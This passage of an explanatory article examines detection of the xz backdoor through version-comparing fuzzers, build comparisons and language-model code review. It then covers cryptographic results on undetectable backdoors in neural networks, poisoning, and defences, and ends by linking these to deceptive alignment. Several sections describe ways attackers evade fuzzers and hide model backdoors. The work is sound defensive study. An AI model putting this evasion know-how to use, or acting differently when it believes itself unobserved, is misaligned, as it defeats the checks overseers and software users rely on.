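| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two libsndfile updates that triggered Lily in every run, so repeating the test would not have cleared them. At the average rate, a distribution that checked 1,000 such updates would get about 43 false alarms, almost certainly more than the number of real backdoors. That would probably be manageable, because Lily also lists the changed lines behind each alarm. For the planted backdoors, the list averaged 12 lines or fewer, even when the update had changed two million lines.

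Lily cannot find a backdoor that was already in the old version, so its developers suggest auditing a project with ROSA first. They have not yet tried Lily on live projects. They also built the benchmark, and only three of its 13 backdoors came from real attacks.

### Five ways to evade Lily

Kokkonis and colleagues also consider how attackers might adapt. The simplest way to evade the check is to skip it, which maintainers of many projects can do. The researchers therefore propose that the platform hosting the code should run Lily outside the project's control. This would matter in a case like xz, where the attacker was a maintainer.

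An attacker could instead put the backdoor in code that the fuzzer rarely reaches. The researchers found that, across 337 commits, the fuzzer covered an average of only about 32 percent of the changed code. They attribute this mostly to old or incomplete harnesses and report that modern ones covered nearly all of the changed code in most commits. Lily caught every planted backdoor at least once, so all of them were within the fuzzer's reach. Its 90 percent detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect backdoors in code that no harness exercises.

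An attacker can also spread a backdoor over several commits. In the 2021 attack on PHP, the attackers inserted their code, removed it and put it back. When the researchers repeated that sequence, Lily detected each insertion in 80 percent of runs and did not flag the removal.

A backdoor might also imitate the program's normal system calls. The researchers cannot rule this out, but they think it would be difficult because the whole combination of calls has to match a normal one. Some of the backdoors in their benchmark used only types of call the program already made, and Lily still detected them.

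Finally, an attacker could corrupt Lily's record of normal behaviour before adding the backdoor. The researchers simulated an extreme case, and detection fell to 54 percent for commits and 46 percent for releases. A stricter mode of Lily brought detection back to 90 and 84 percent but raised false alarms to about 3 and 18 percent. They recommend using the stricter mode for random spot checks.

### Would either tool have caught the xz backdoor?

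Kokkonis and colleagues write that Lily would likely have prevented three real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. They do not claim this for xz, and their test cases do not include it.

A tester would have had to fuzz sshd to have any chance of detecting the backdoor, because the hidden code stopped in any other program. Fuzzing xz Utils would only have compressed and decompressed data. Lily is designed to catch backdoors that arrive through another project's library. When a distribution checks a new package, Lily compares it with the old package and the old versions of the libraries it used. But all 13 backdoors in Lily's tests were planted directly in the program under test, so the tests don't show how well this works. In early 2024, a distribution would also have had to test sshd again when only liblzma had changed.

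The build conditions would have been a problem for Lily in particular. It compiles the program from source with AFL++'s additions to the compiler, which makes fuzzing two to ten times faster than running a finished binary in an emulator. The attacker's script inserted the backdoor only during a Debian or RPM package build in which the compiler command was `gcc`. A special fuzzing build would probably have met neither condition, so Lily would have compared two clean copies of liblzma.

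ROSA would have done better here. It runs finished binaries in an emulator, so a tester could have given it Debian's own backdoored packages. Half of its fuzzing processes also trace the libraries the program loads. Kokkonis and colleagues support ROSA only on x86-64 Linux, the one platform on which the backdoor ran. The tester would still have had to start sshd from its normal path and clear the `TERM` variable, which a fuzzer started in a terminal window would normally pass on.

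Neither AFL++ nor ROSA would have found the trigger, a valid Ed448 signature. A signature with one wrong byte fails just as a random one does, so AFL++ could not have built a valid one piece by piece, and liblzma contained none to copy. sshd behaved normally after a failed check, so ROSA would have had no unusual response to report.

If someone had supplied a valid login from the attacker, ROSA, unlike OSS-Fuzz, would probably have flagged the backdoor, because sshd makes very different system calls when it starts a command for someone who has not logged in than when it rejects a key.

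Kokkonis and colleagues argue that an unguessable trigger can expose an attacker, because projects that use fuzzing get coverage reports, and a new block of code that no input ever reaches may lead someone to ask what it is for. They suggest that the xz attackers may have disabled fuzzing in CI for this reason. However, the July 2023 request disabled only ifunc and left fuzzing on. A coverage report would not have shown a gap anyway, because these reports list lines of source code and the attacker supplied the hidden functions already compiled.

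### Could start-up behaviour have given it away?

The backdoor searched slowly for function names when sshd started, the one conspicuous thing it did without a trigger. A tool could have examined this search without forging a signature.

ROSA and Lily would probably still have missed the xz backdoor. Both monitor system calls, but the hidden code worked on sshd's own memory at start-up, which doesn't obviously require a system call.

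Even if the start-up code had made new system calls, the two tools would not have flagged them, because they look for inputs that make a program depart from its usual behaviour. The hidden code ran every time sshd started, whatever the input. In ROSA, both runs in each comparison would have included the calls, and Lily would have treated them as normal for the new version, like the log entry for every request. A tester could drop Lily's requirement that behaviour be unusual for the new version and compare the two versions directly, but that variant raised false alarms in 58 percent of runs on releases.

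Freund's comparison of `sshd -h` with and without a terminal type was also a metamorphic test. It measured time instead of system calls, and its relation was that the terminal type should not affect how long a program takes to print a help message.

An automated version of that test could start each installed service in several environments, with the old and new versions of its libraries, and count the instructions the processor executes before any input arrives. It would have to use the distribution's finished packages and start each service the way the system does. The main problem would be false alarms, because a legitimate update can also add work at start-up. An attacker who knew about the test could delay most of the searching until someone connected, as Freund suggested. But he thought tens of milliseconds would remain, which is long compared with the normal running time of `sshd -h`,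 so an instruction count might still have shown the difference.

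## Which other checks would have exposed it?

The attacker could stop the backdoor from running in tests, but its code still had to be in the files that distributions downloaded, built and shipped. A packager who compared those files with clean ones could have found it without having the attacker's key or starting sshd. The strongest check of this kind is to build liblzma once from the tarball and once from the repository, then compare the results. This would have exposed the backdoor in a Debian or Fedora package, but it would not help against an attacker who puts everything in the repository.

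### Comparing the tarball with the repository

A short script can list the differences between a release tarball and the repository's files for the same version. For xz 5.6.0 the list would have included `build-to-host.m4`, the altered macro file that started the attack during the build. It would also have included `configure` and other generated files that belong in a tarball.

After the attack, someone proposed that the Linux distribution NixOS check its tarballs against GitHub's automatic archives. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that this doesn't work in practice, because harmless differences between the two are not unusual. Java packages have similar mismatches. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) found that 23 of 28 packages came with at least one source file that was missing from the project's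 repository, and packagers will learn to ignore a check that flags most packages.

The comparison becomes useful if the packager also works out where each extra file should have come from. `build-to-host.m4` should have been a copy of a GNU file, and Malka's diff of the two has fewer than 30 added lines. Russ Cox thought those lines would look plausible to most readers. But a packager who saw them in isolation could at least have asked why xz needed its own version of a standard macro, and why it was numbered 30 when GNU's was numbered 3.

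The high number had a practical purpose. Many Debian packages run `autoreconf` to generate a new `configure` script instead of trusting the one in the tarball. But `autoreconf` builds the script from macro files that also come from the tarball, so a doctored macro can still affect the result. `autoreconf` can replace an outdated macro with a newer copy, using version numbers to decide which is newer. Simon McVittie of Debian pointed out on the security mailing list that the number therefore matters to an attacker who wants a modified macro to survive this step.

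A distribution can avoid the problem by building from the automatic archive, which never contained the altered macro. Few did so in 2024. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the automatic archive. The researchers could not tell where the code for nine others came from, and the rest used hand-made tarballs or a separate download site. Some projects offer no alternative. For example, the maintainer of the mail server Postfix has said he would never share code before releasing it.

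NixOS packagers usually prefer the automatic archives, but they used Jia Tan's tarball for xz because of a circular dependency. Building xz from the repository requires autoconf, and building autoconf requires xz. The tarball came with a finished `configure` script, so NixOS could build xz before it had autoconf.

Projects can also make the tarball verifiable. PostgreSQL has made its tarballs reproducible, so anyone can generate one from the repository and check that it matches the published file. Lins and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms encourage projects to generate tarballs automatically, from instructions in the repository, and label hand-uploaded files as less trustworthy. The PostgreSQL method needs the maintainers' cooperation, though, and Jia Tan was the maintainer who made xz's tarballs in early 2024.

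Two years later, attackers were still publishing packages that matched no public source. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026), attackers poisoned 170 packages on the main download sites for JavaScript and Python code within five hours on 11 May 2026. One was a version of the Python package `mistralai` that had no matching release in the project's repository, so a comparison with the repository would have exposed it immediately. But the attackers also committed code directly to the repository of another project, TanStack, where a comparison might have found nothing wrong.

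### Building from two sources

A build is reproducible if identical source always gives an identical binary. Other people can then rebuild a package and check that the distribution's binary came from the published source. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes a service that does this for Arch Linux. Such a service can detect an attacker who has broken into the distribution's build machines and altered the output.

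A reproducible-build check alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the attacker had altered the source archive. Debian's build machines and an independent verifier would both have started from Jia Tan's tarball, run the hidden script and produced the same backdoored library. The verifier would have correctly confirmed that the binary matched its source.

Malka built xz a second time from GitHub's automatic archive, at a later stage when autoconf was available, and compared the two copies of liblzma. If the tarball differs from the repository only in harmless ways, such as including a ready-made `configure` script, both archives should produce the same library.

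Malka then tried this on the backdoored 5.6.1, and the two copies were identical. NixOS had shipped the malicious tarball, but the injection script exited during the build because its conditions were not met, as the NixOS forum thread *CVE-2024-3094* explained at the time of the disclosure. The script added the backdoor only after Malka set the variable `RPM_ARCH`, one of the signs it used to detect a package build. The copy from the tarball then grew to 258 kilobytes, while the one from the repository was 210. Listing the names in each library showed three that appeared only in the larger one, including `_get_cpuid`, the backdoor's entry point.

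So despite its title, the article does not show that NixOS would have detected the attack. The check would have passed there, as Malka acknowledges in a footnote. It would have worked in the distributions the attacker targeted, since their normal package builds met the script's conditions. If Debian had built 5.6.0 from both archives in late February 2024, the difference should have shown up before anyone installed the package. Freund later made much the same comparison by accident, when he built liblzma from GitHub's archive and the slowness disappeared.

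This gives the check an advantage over fuzzing. An attacker who wants to infect Debian's packages has to let the malicious code into Debian's builds, and those are the builds the check compares. The check doesn't depend on the backdoor's later conditions, from the path of sshd to the signature.

The check requires reproducible builds. Malka rebuilt the core packages of NixOS from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time. On 12 of those dates, one or two other core packages were not reproducible, usually the same ones, such as the compiler gcc until 2021. Across the distribution as a whole, *Nix* (2026) reports that between 69 and 91 percent of packages were reproducible, and that the share tended to rise over time. The most common cause of failure was that the build recorded when it ran.

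A distribution could exempt packages that always fail reproducibility checks, but a malicious maintainer might then make a package unreproducible on an innocent pretext, for example by adding the build time to a version message.

Both builds also have to use trustworthy tools. If a compromised compiler inserts the same code into both copies, they will match. xz is an unusual case because distributions use it to unpack the source code of other programs, so Malka has to assume that the suspect xz does not tamper with the second build. He considers such an attack possible but extremely complex. Some distributions reduce the risk by building their tools up from a very small starting program. The one Guix uses is 357 bytes long.

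### Keeping test files out of the build

The altered macro was only in the tarball, but the two test files that held the payload were also in the repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) attributes the attack to a lack of isolation between build phases. It proposes using a sandbox to keep the phases separate, and reports that building xz this way produces a liblzma without the backdoor.

A packager could get a similar result for xz by removing the compressed sample files before the build and restoring them for the tests. If the altered macro found no file matching its search pattern, it left its hidden command empty. The compiler would then have produced a clean library, because liblzma itself does not need the samples.

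Removing the sample files would have blocked the attack without revealing it. To detect the attack, the packager would have to build the library with and without the samples and compare the results. Unlike Malka's check, which also compares two builds, this one would work even if the macro had been in the repository too. But an attacker could then hide the payload in a file that the compiler does need, such as a long table of constants.

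Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate test files instead of the finished files. This would have made the two doctored files harder to justify, but the xz project could not easily adopt it because many of its older test files are handmade.

### Searching other packages for the same attack

Soon after the disclosure, Hank Leininger and Gentoo's Sam James began searching whole distributions for similar backdoors with a set of tools called distro-backdoor-scanner. Leininger reported that by late April 2024 they had unpacked about 40,000 Debian, 19,000 Gentoo, 11,000 Arch and 9,000 Rocky Linux packages. They searched these for scripts like the attacker's and for unusual combinations of command options that the same person might have used elsewhere. Every match outside xz was a false alarm.

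That result is weak evidence that no other backdoors existed. Bachmeyer replied that the attacker had designed the outer scripts for xz, and that few other projects keep `.xz` files among their tests. The parts an attacker might reuse, the later script and the object file, were hidden in a way that no scanner could plausibly find. He thought a search for matching text had only a tiny chance of turning up a different backdoor.

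Leininger was looking for the past mistakes of someone who had not expected such a search, though he agreed that anyone who expects one can change their habits. The xz attack had so many parts that it might have been the second or third version of a toolkit, and an earlier version might have had fewer layers of disguise. He had helped analyse backdoors in `configure` scripts about 20 years before, and hoped to find something between those and xz.

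The two researchers also compared about 50,000 macro files with every version that projects such as GNU had published. About 5,000 matched none of them, too many to read. Only three had a suspiciously large jump in version number, the file from xz and two that seemed harmless. But the researchers chose this rule because they already knew what the attacker had done, so its few false alarms don't show how well it would detect an unknown attack. It would have missed the xz file if the attacker had numbered it 4 instead of 30.

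Leininger came to prefer rules that allow only what is known to be good. Bachmeyer had suggested cataloguing each macro separately, which would let a scanner clear an unfamiliar file if every macro in it was already in the catalogue. The altered macro would have failed this test without anyone having to guess the attacker's methods. Many harmless macros would presumably have failed too, because honest projects write their own.

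Leininger also wanted to count the packages that use ifunc. If 15 in 10,000 did, distributions could examine them all and raise an alert whenever another package began to use ifunc. Such an alert would have flagged xz. If 1,000 did, he would probably give up.

### Fewer dependencies and sandboxed libraries

The backdoor could reach sshd only through the chain of libraries linking sshd to liblzma, and systemd's developers were already about to break that chain for other reasons.

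When a program does need a library, developers can run the library in a separate process with few permissions. The program sends it compressed data and receives the decompressed data, and the library cannot access the program's memory. Lins and colleagues give the example of Android, which moved its media decoders into a tightly restricted sandbox after the Stagefright vulnerability. Web browsers isolate their parts in a similar way. Passing data between processes takes some time, but the researchers regard the programming effort as the greater obstacle, since each of these sandboxes needed its own design. They knew of no general tool that would automate most of that effort.

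Sandboxing liblzma would have stopped it from redirecting sshd's signature check, but the library would have looked the same, and Freund would have had no slow logins to investigate. The backdoored library could then have spread into stable releases. Version 5.6.1 could already run further scripts from new test files, so the attacker would have had a convenient way to try another target later.

A sandbox also doesn't stop the library from producing malicious output. Bachmeyer noted that many Linux kernels are compressed with xz during their build, so a backdoored `xz` command could insert malicious code into a kernel while compressing it. The command would only need to alter the file it was given, without accessing another process's memory. He suggested decompressing the kernel with independent software and checking that the result matched the original. Leininger and James had already run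 this kind of comparison on source archives and had found only minor bugs in the other decompressors.

### Language models as reviewers

Distributions receive far more code than people can read, and in a compiled library the malicious part may be a few functions among hundreds. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could do this reading. Their system works on two versions of a compiled program:

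1. A tool turns both versions back into approximate source code and discards every function that has not changed.
2. A language model summarises each remaining function. It starts with functions that depend on no others in the set, so that it can use their summaries when it reaches the functions that call them.
3. The model rates each function on five scales, including how sensitive its behaviour is and what harm it could do to confidential data. A formula combines these into a score from 0 to 10.
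4. A model reads the summaries of the highest-scoring functions and labels the update malicious or benign.

The researchers ran this on liblzma from xz 5.4.7 and from the backdoored 5.6.0, which left 79 functions to examine. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini both ranked malicious functions among their top five. GPT-5 classified the update as malicious whichever model had written the summaries. GPT-5 mini classified it as malicious when given GPT-5's summaries, but as benign when given its own.

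GPT-5's description of the code was accurate in at least one important detail, a new function that did something extra only when a counter stood at 1. The backdoor used this counter to wait for the second resolver call, and GPT-5 called the behavior "atypical for liblzma". GPT-5 flagged the code as suspicious without running it, so the conditions that kept the backdoor inactive in tests did not prevent detection.

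But GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of the backdoor. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, more than a year after researchers had published detailed analyses of the backdoor, and its summaries mention liblzma by name. The summaries don't mention the attack, but a model trained on descriptions of a counter in liblzma's resolver will probably rate one as more suspicious. The experiment also covered only one pair of versions, with no clean xz update for comparison. A fairer test would move the same code to a less famous library.

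The researchers' larger benchmark avoids this problem but uses simpler malware. They took 98 updates to six open-source projects and made three infected copies of each, one with ransomware, one with a remote-control program and one with a program for attacking other servers. Each malicious program was activated by something normal use would not supply, such as a secret command option. They left out GPT-5 because of its cost, but GPT-5 mini, in its best configuration, flagged 64 percent of the infected updates, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct.

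The second figure would be far lower in practice, because three-quarters of the updates in the benchmark were infected. The overall results imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, or 4 percent, and the results for individual programs add up to somewhat more. If one real update in 10,000 had a backdoor, a distribution that checked 10,000 updates would get about 400 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. Most of the benchmark's false alarms came from OpenSSL and the archiving program tar, probably because they normally encrypt data or access many files, which is also typical of malware.

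Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily, the fuzzer that compares two versions, on releases and found a similar false-alarm rate and a higher detection rate, though the benchmarks differ. Lily would miss a backdoor if it never produced the trigger, whereas a language model would miss one if it read the malicious code without recognising it. Both models in the xz experiment date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

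A language model would have an easier task reviewing the output of Malka's check. Between 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, liblzma had also changed for ordinary reasons, so the model had to decide which changes looked wrong. Builds of 5.6.0 from the tarball and the repository should be identical, so any code found in only one would already need an explanation. The model would only have to help a packager understand what that code did.

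## What can a clean test record prove when the fault was placed on purpose?

A long run of random tests without a failure puts an upper limit on how often a program fails on similar inputs. It gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one input that triggers the backdoor and can make that input too rare for random tests to hit. In 2022, cryptographers proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a neural network in the same way. For some special kinds of network, even a defender who can read the whole network cannot detect the backdoor.

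### Estimating the risk of accidental faults

Suppose a tester picks 3,000 files at random from those that people actually compress, and the compressor handles every one correctly. If it failed on a fraction p of such files, the chance of 3,000 successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 percent at p = 1/1,000 and smaller at higher failure rates, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the compressor fails on fewer than one file in 1,000.

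If n independent tests all pass, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme used a fuzzer's coverage records to estimate how much remained undiscovered. He treated fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of species, where a species might be a branch of the code. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more still undiscovered. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation is a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

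Suppose a fuzzer has run ten million inputs, and 50 branches were each reached by only one of them. The chance that the next input reaches a new branch is then about 50 in ten million, or five in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if the fuzzer has found no error so far, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because the first error would itself be a new discovery. The rule of three would give a smaller upper limit, 0.3 in a million, but it doesn't show whether the fuzzer is still reaching new branches.

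Both methods assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the tested ones. That is already doubtful for a fuzzer, because it produces many mutated inputs that no user would. With an attacker, the assumption fails completely. If someone had tested the backdoored sshd with three million ordinary logins and seen nothing wrong, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than one ordinary login in a million triggers a fault. That conclusion would have been correct, but the attacker could still have got in at the first attempt.

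### The odds of guessing a trigger

A tester who runs a billion random tests a second completes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 2⁵⁵, in a year. The table shows how those tests would fare against a backdoor with a single trigger of a given length.

| Length of trigger | Possible values | Chance of hitting it in a year | Time to try every value once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | practically certain | 4.3 seconds |
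| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.17% | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10⁻²² | about 10²² years |

A thousand such machines would try every 64-bit value in about seven months, but they would make no practical difference at 128 bits.

After a year of testing without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10⁻¹⁶ on the failure rate. The chance that a random input matches a 64-bit trigger is about 1,750 times smaller than that bound, so the tester should expect a clean record whether or not the backdoor exists. If the tester thought beforehand that there was a 1 percent chance of such a backdoor, the clean record should lower that estimate only to 0.998 percent.

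The 32-bit row is different because the tester can try every input, and a clean record then proves that no trigger exists. But the inputs include everything the program can react to. The xz backdoor also checked the program's path and environment variables, so trying every possible file would not have been enough.

Coverage feedback can greatly improve these odds. A fuzzer that can guess an eight-byte trigger one byte at a time, as in the sudo example, needs at most 2,048 tries aimed at the right bytes, instead of up to 256⁸.

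An attacker can remove most of this help by storing a hash of the trigger, a value that is easy to compute from the trigger but hard to reverse. The program hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash. A fuzzer might find an input whose hash has the right first byte after a few hundred tries, but its next change to that input scrambles the whole hash, including that byte, so it makes no lasting progress.

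Coverage feedback provably doesn't help a fuzzer pass a signature check like the one in the xz backdoor. Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure only if nobody can forge a signature, even if they have the public key and can run the verification code as often as they like while watching every step. A coverage-guided fuzzer has no more information than that, so if it could find a valid signature, it would have broken the scheme.

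### A signature check inside a neural network

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of numbers called weights. A training program, not a developer, adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on example data, so a customer who buys a trained network has no readable source code to review.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has added a backdoor and sells customers a service that gets their applications approved by changing them slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

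Their construction works with any model. The attacker treats part of the input as a place for the desired answer and a signature:

```python
def backdoored_model(application, answer, signature):
    if verify(public_key, (application, answer), signature):
        return answer
    return original_model(application, answer, signature)
```

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the application and the desired answer with a private key and writes the result into the parts of the input set aside for it. If the signature is n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits. Hundreds of extra bits fit much more easily in a photograph than in a short loan form, which has little room for them.

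Black-box tests cannot find this backdoor because the two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, and no efficient method can do that if the signature scheme is secure. A method is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. This proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but almost all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

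The theorem covers every black-box test, including those not yet invented. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help outsiders either, because a signature that is valid for one application doesn't work for another.

A defender with white-box access is in a better position because they may notice that the network contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. They still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. Similarly, researchers could read the public key in the xz backdoor's code but could not use the backdoor.

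The 2022 paper shows how an attacker can prevent a customer from removing the backdoor through further training. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Training nudges each weight in whichever direction improves the answers, but a small change to one weight affects only one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The training program therefore finds no direction that helps and leaves every weight unchanged. However, a customer who tried to train the network on new data would notice that nothing changed.

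### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

The 2022 paper also has a white-box result, for a much narrower class of networks. These have one hidden layer, which the developer fills with random numbers and never trains. For an input x, each unit in that layer computes

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding the results. The developer trains only the final step, which adds up the cosines with different weights and answers yes if the total is positive.

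The attacker follows this procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Each list g looks as if it came from the usual bell curve, but for a secret list s, ⟨g, s⟩ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. When the attacker adds s to an input, the angle inside every cosine moves by half a turn plus some number of whole turns. Every cosine changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

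Anyone who knows s can quickly confirm the pattern. Without s, distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The backdoor therefore stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers.

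Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor a proof of concept. In most networks, training changes every layer from its random starting values, and their proof does not show that the hidden pattern would survive training. The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, then add s to other inputs.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker gains little from having the backdoor's secret, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to an input that fool the network at least as well.

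*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof also requires the weights to come from a known random distribution, so that "looks clean" has an exact meaning. Nobody knows what distribution a trained language model's weights should follow, so the proof doesn't apply to such a model. For the same reason, a defender has no clean baseline to compare it with.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random layer that compresses its input, the later layers must neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker then knows a secret list of numbers, z, that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output.

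Honestly trained networks of this kind also have such lists, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker chooses z first and builds the random layer around it. The resulting network is so close to an honest one that even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. If the first layer turns a million numbers into 100, for example, the best possible detector would do only about 1 percent better than guessing, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. But this backdoor is weaker than the one in the bank example, because it lets the attacker pass off one input as another but not dictate the answer.

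Another approach relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses it to plant backdoors that stay hidden from white-box inspection, including in language models. But honest developers would have to obfuscate their models too, or the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. This kind of obfuscation is also still far too slow for practical use.

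### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without having to find them, much as handwashing removes germs without anyone having to see them. The method builds on a 1980s technique for correcting programs that are usually right.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and someone may have tampered with its answer to 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 61, and asks three other questions:

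1. 27 + 61, which gives 88.
2. 45 − 61, which gives 84, because −16 and 84 differ by 100.
3. 88 + 84, which gives 72.

The random number cancels out, leaving 72, the right answer to 27 + 45. An attacker who tampered with that one sum could not have predicted which questions the user would ask instead. Even if the program gives wrong answers to 15 percent of all questions, scattered at random, all three answers will be right about 61 percent of the time. The user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result.

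This method needs no access to the program's code, and it would work just as well against a backdoor with an unforgeable signature. It requires the right answers to follow a known rule that connects different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that the method works when the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a wider class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proof makes no assumptions about the suspect model that the user can't check, so an attacker can't defeat the method by building the model differently. But nobody knows a comparable rule for the tasks people give language models. For example, a request to summarise a contract can't be split into random requests whose answers combine into the summary.

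A simpler defence, which the 2022 paper analyses, adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the answers. It works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works despite it, or corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs.

The customer can also try to prevent the backdoor during training. If the customer supplies the random numbers and the company proves that it followed an agreed procedure, the attack on the random layer fails. Such proofs take far more work than the training. They also don't help a bank that hired the company because the bank had no procedure of its own.

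### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, only to recognise it when it arrives. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary yes-or-no function and a source of inputs.
2. One input is picked at random from that source to be the trigger.
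3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender gets either the ordinary function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

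With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by retraining. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender collects the suspect function's answers to 200,000 random inputs and trains a new function on them. About 82 percent of the time, none of those inputs is affected and the new function learns only ordinary behaviour. The defender then compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input, repeats the procedure with new samples, and takes a majority vote.

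Rarity made the trigger nearly impossible to find by random testing, but here it helps the defender, who can collect more clean examples before running into an affected input. The method works reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For large neural networks d is enormous, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The exact method also takes exponential time.

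With realistic computing power, the result depends on the class of functions. If a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, the class is called efficiently learnable, and an efficient defence also exists for it. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Even when given the whole circuit and the trigger, the defender can do hardly better than guess at random.

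Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs no retraining. A decision tree puts its input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each question halves the share of random inputs that get that far. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore has to come after many questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes through 20 or more questions, so a defender can reject any input that goes that deep. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it uses information about how the function reached its answer. They have few other examples, and a colleague found a backdoored logic formula in which every individual step looks normal.

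### Backdoors planted through training data

The undetectable backdoors described so far require an attacker who builds the function, sets the weights or controls the random numbers. Many practical attacks instead use poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the desired response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the rule behind such a backdoor is easy to plant, it is also possible to work out.

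The argument is that planting a rule through labelled examples is the same task as learning it. If training can pick up the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key can affect the model only through the labels. The proof doesn't cover attackers who also design the poisoned inputs around the key.

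Kaneko tested this on four language models with between seven and nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. For an easy rule, the trigger was any list with a number of at least 512 in one secret position. For a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret factors, add the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the results on new lists were:

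| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| Hard | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The models had memorised many of their training examples for the hard rule, but had learned nothing they could apply to a new list.

The result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that getting them is the remaining obstacle. An attacker can exploit this without cryptography by using a fixed phrase of 128 random bits as the trigger. Anyone who sees the phrase once can copy it, but the table of trigger lengths gives the odds that a black-box tester who has never seen it will find it, unless the model reacts to near misses.

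Access to the weights may help close that gap. Kaneko also planted backdoors that required between one and ten specific strings to appear together, then used Piccolo, an existing search method, to propose likely triggers from the weights. This gave the defender good enough examples for up to eight strings, though the defender usually needed more samples. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

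Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently when it does not. Such a system would resemble a backdoored function whose trigger is an input that rarely or never occurs in training.

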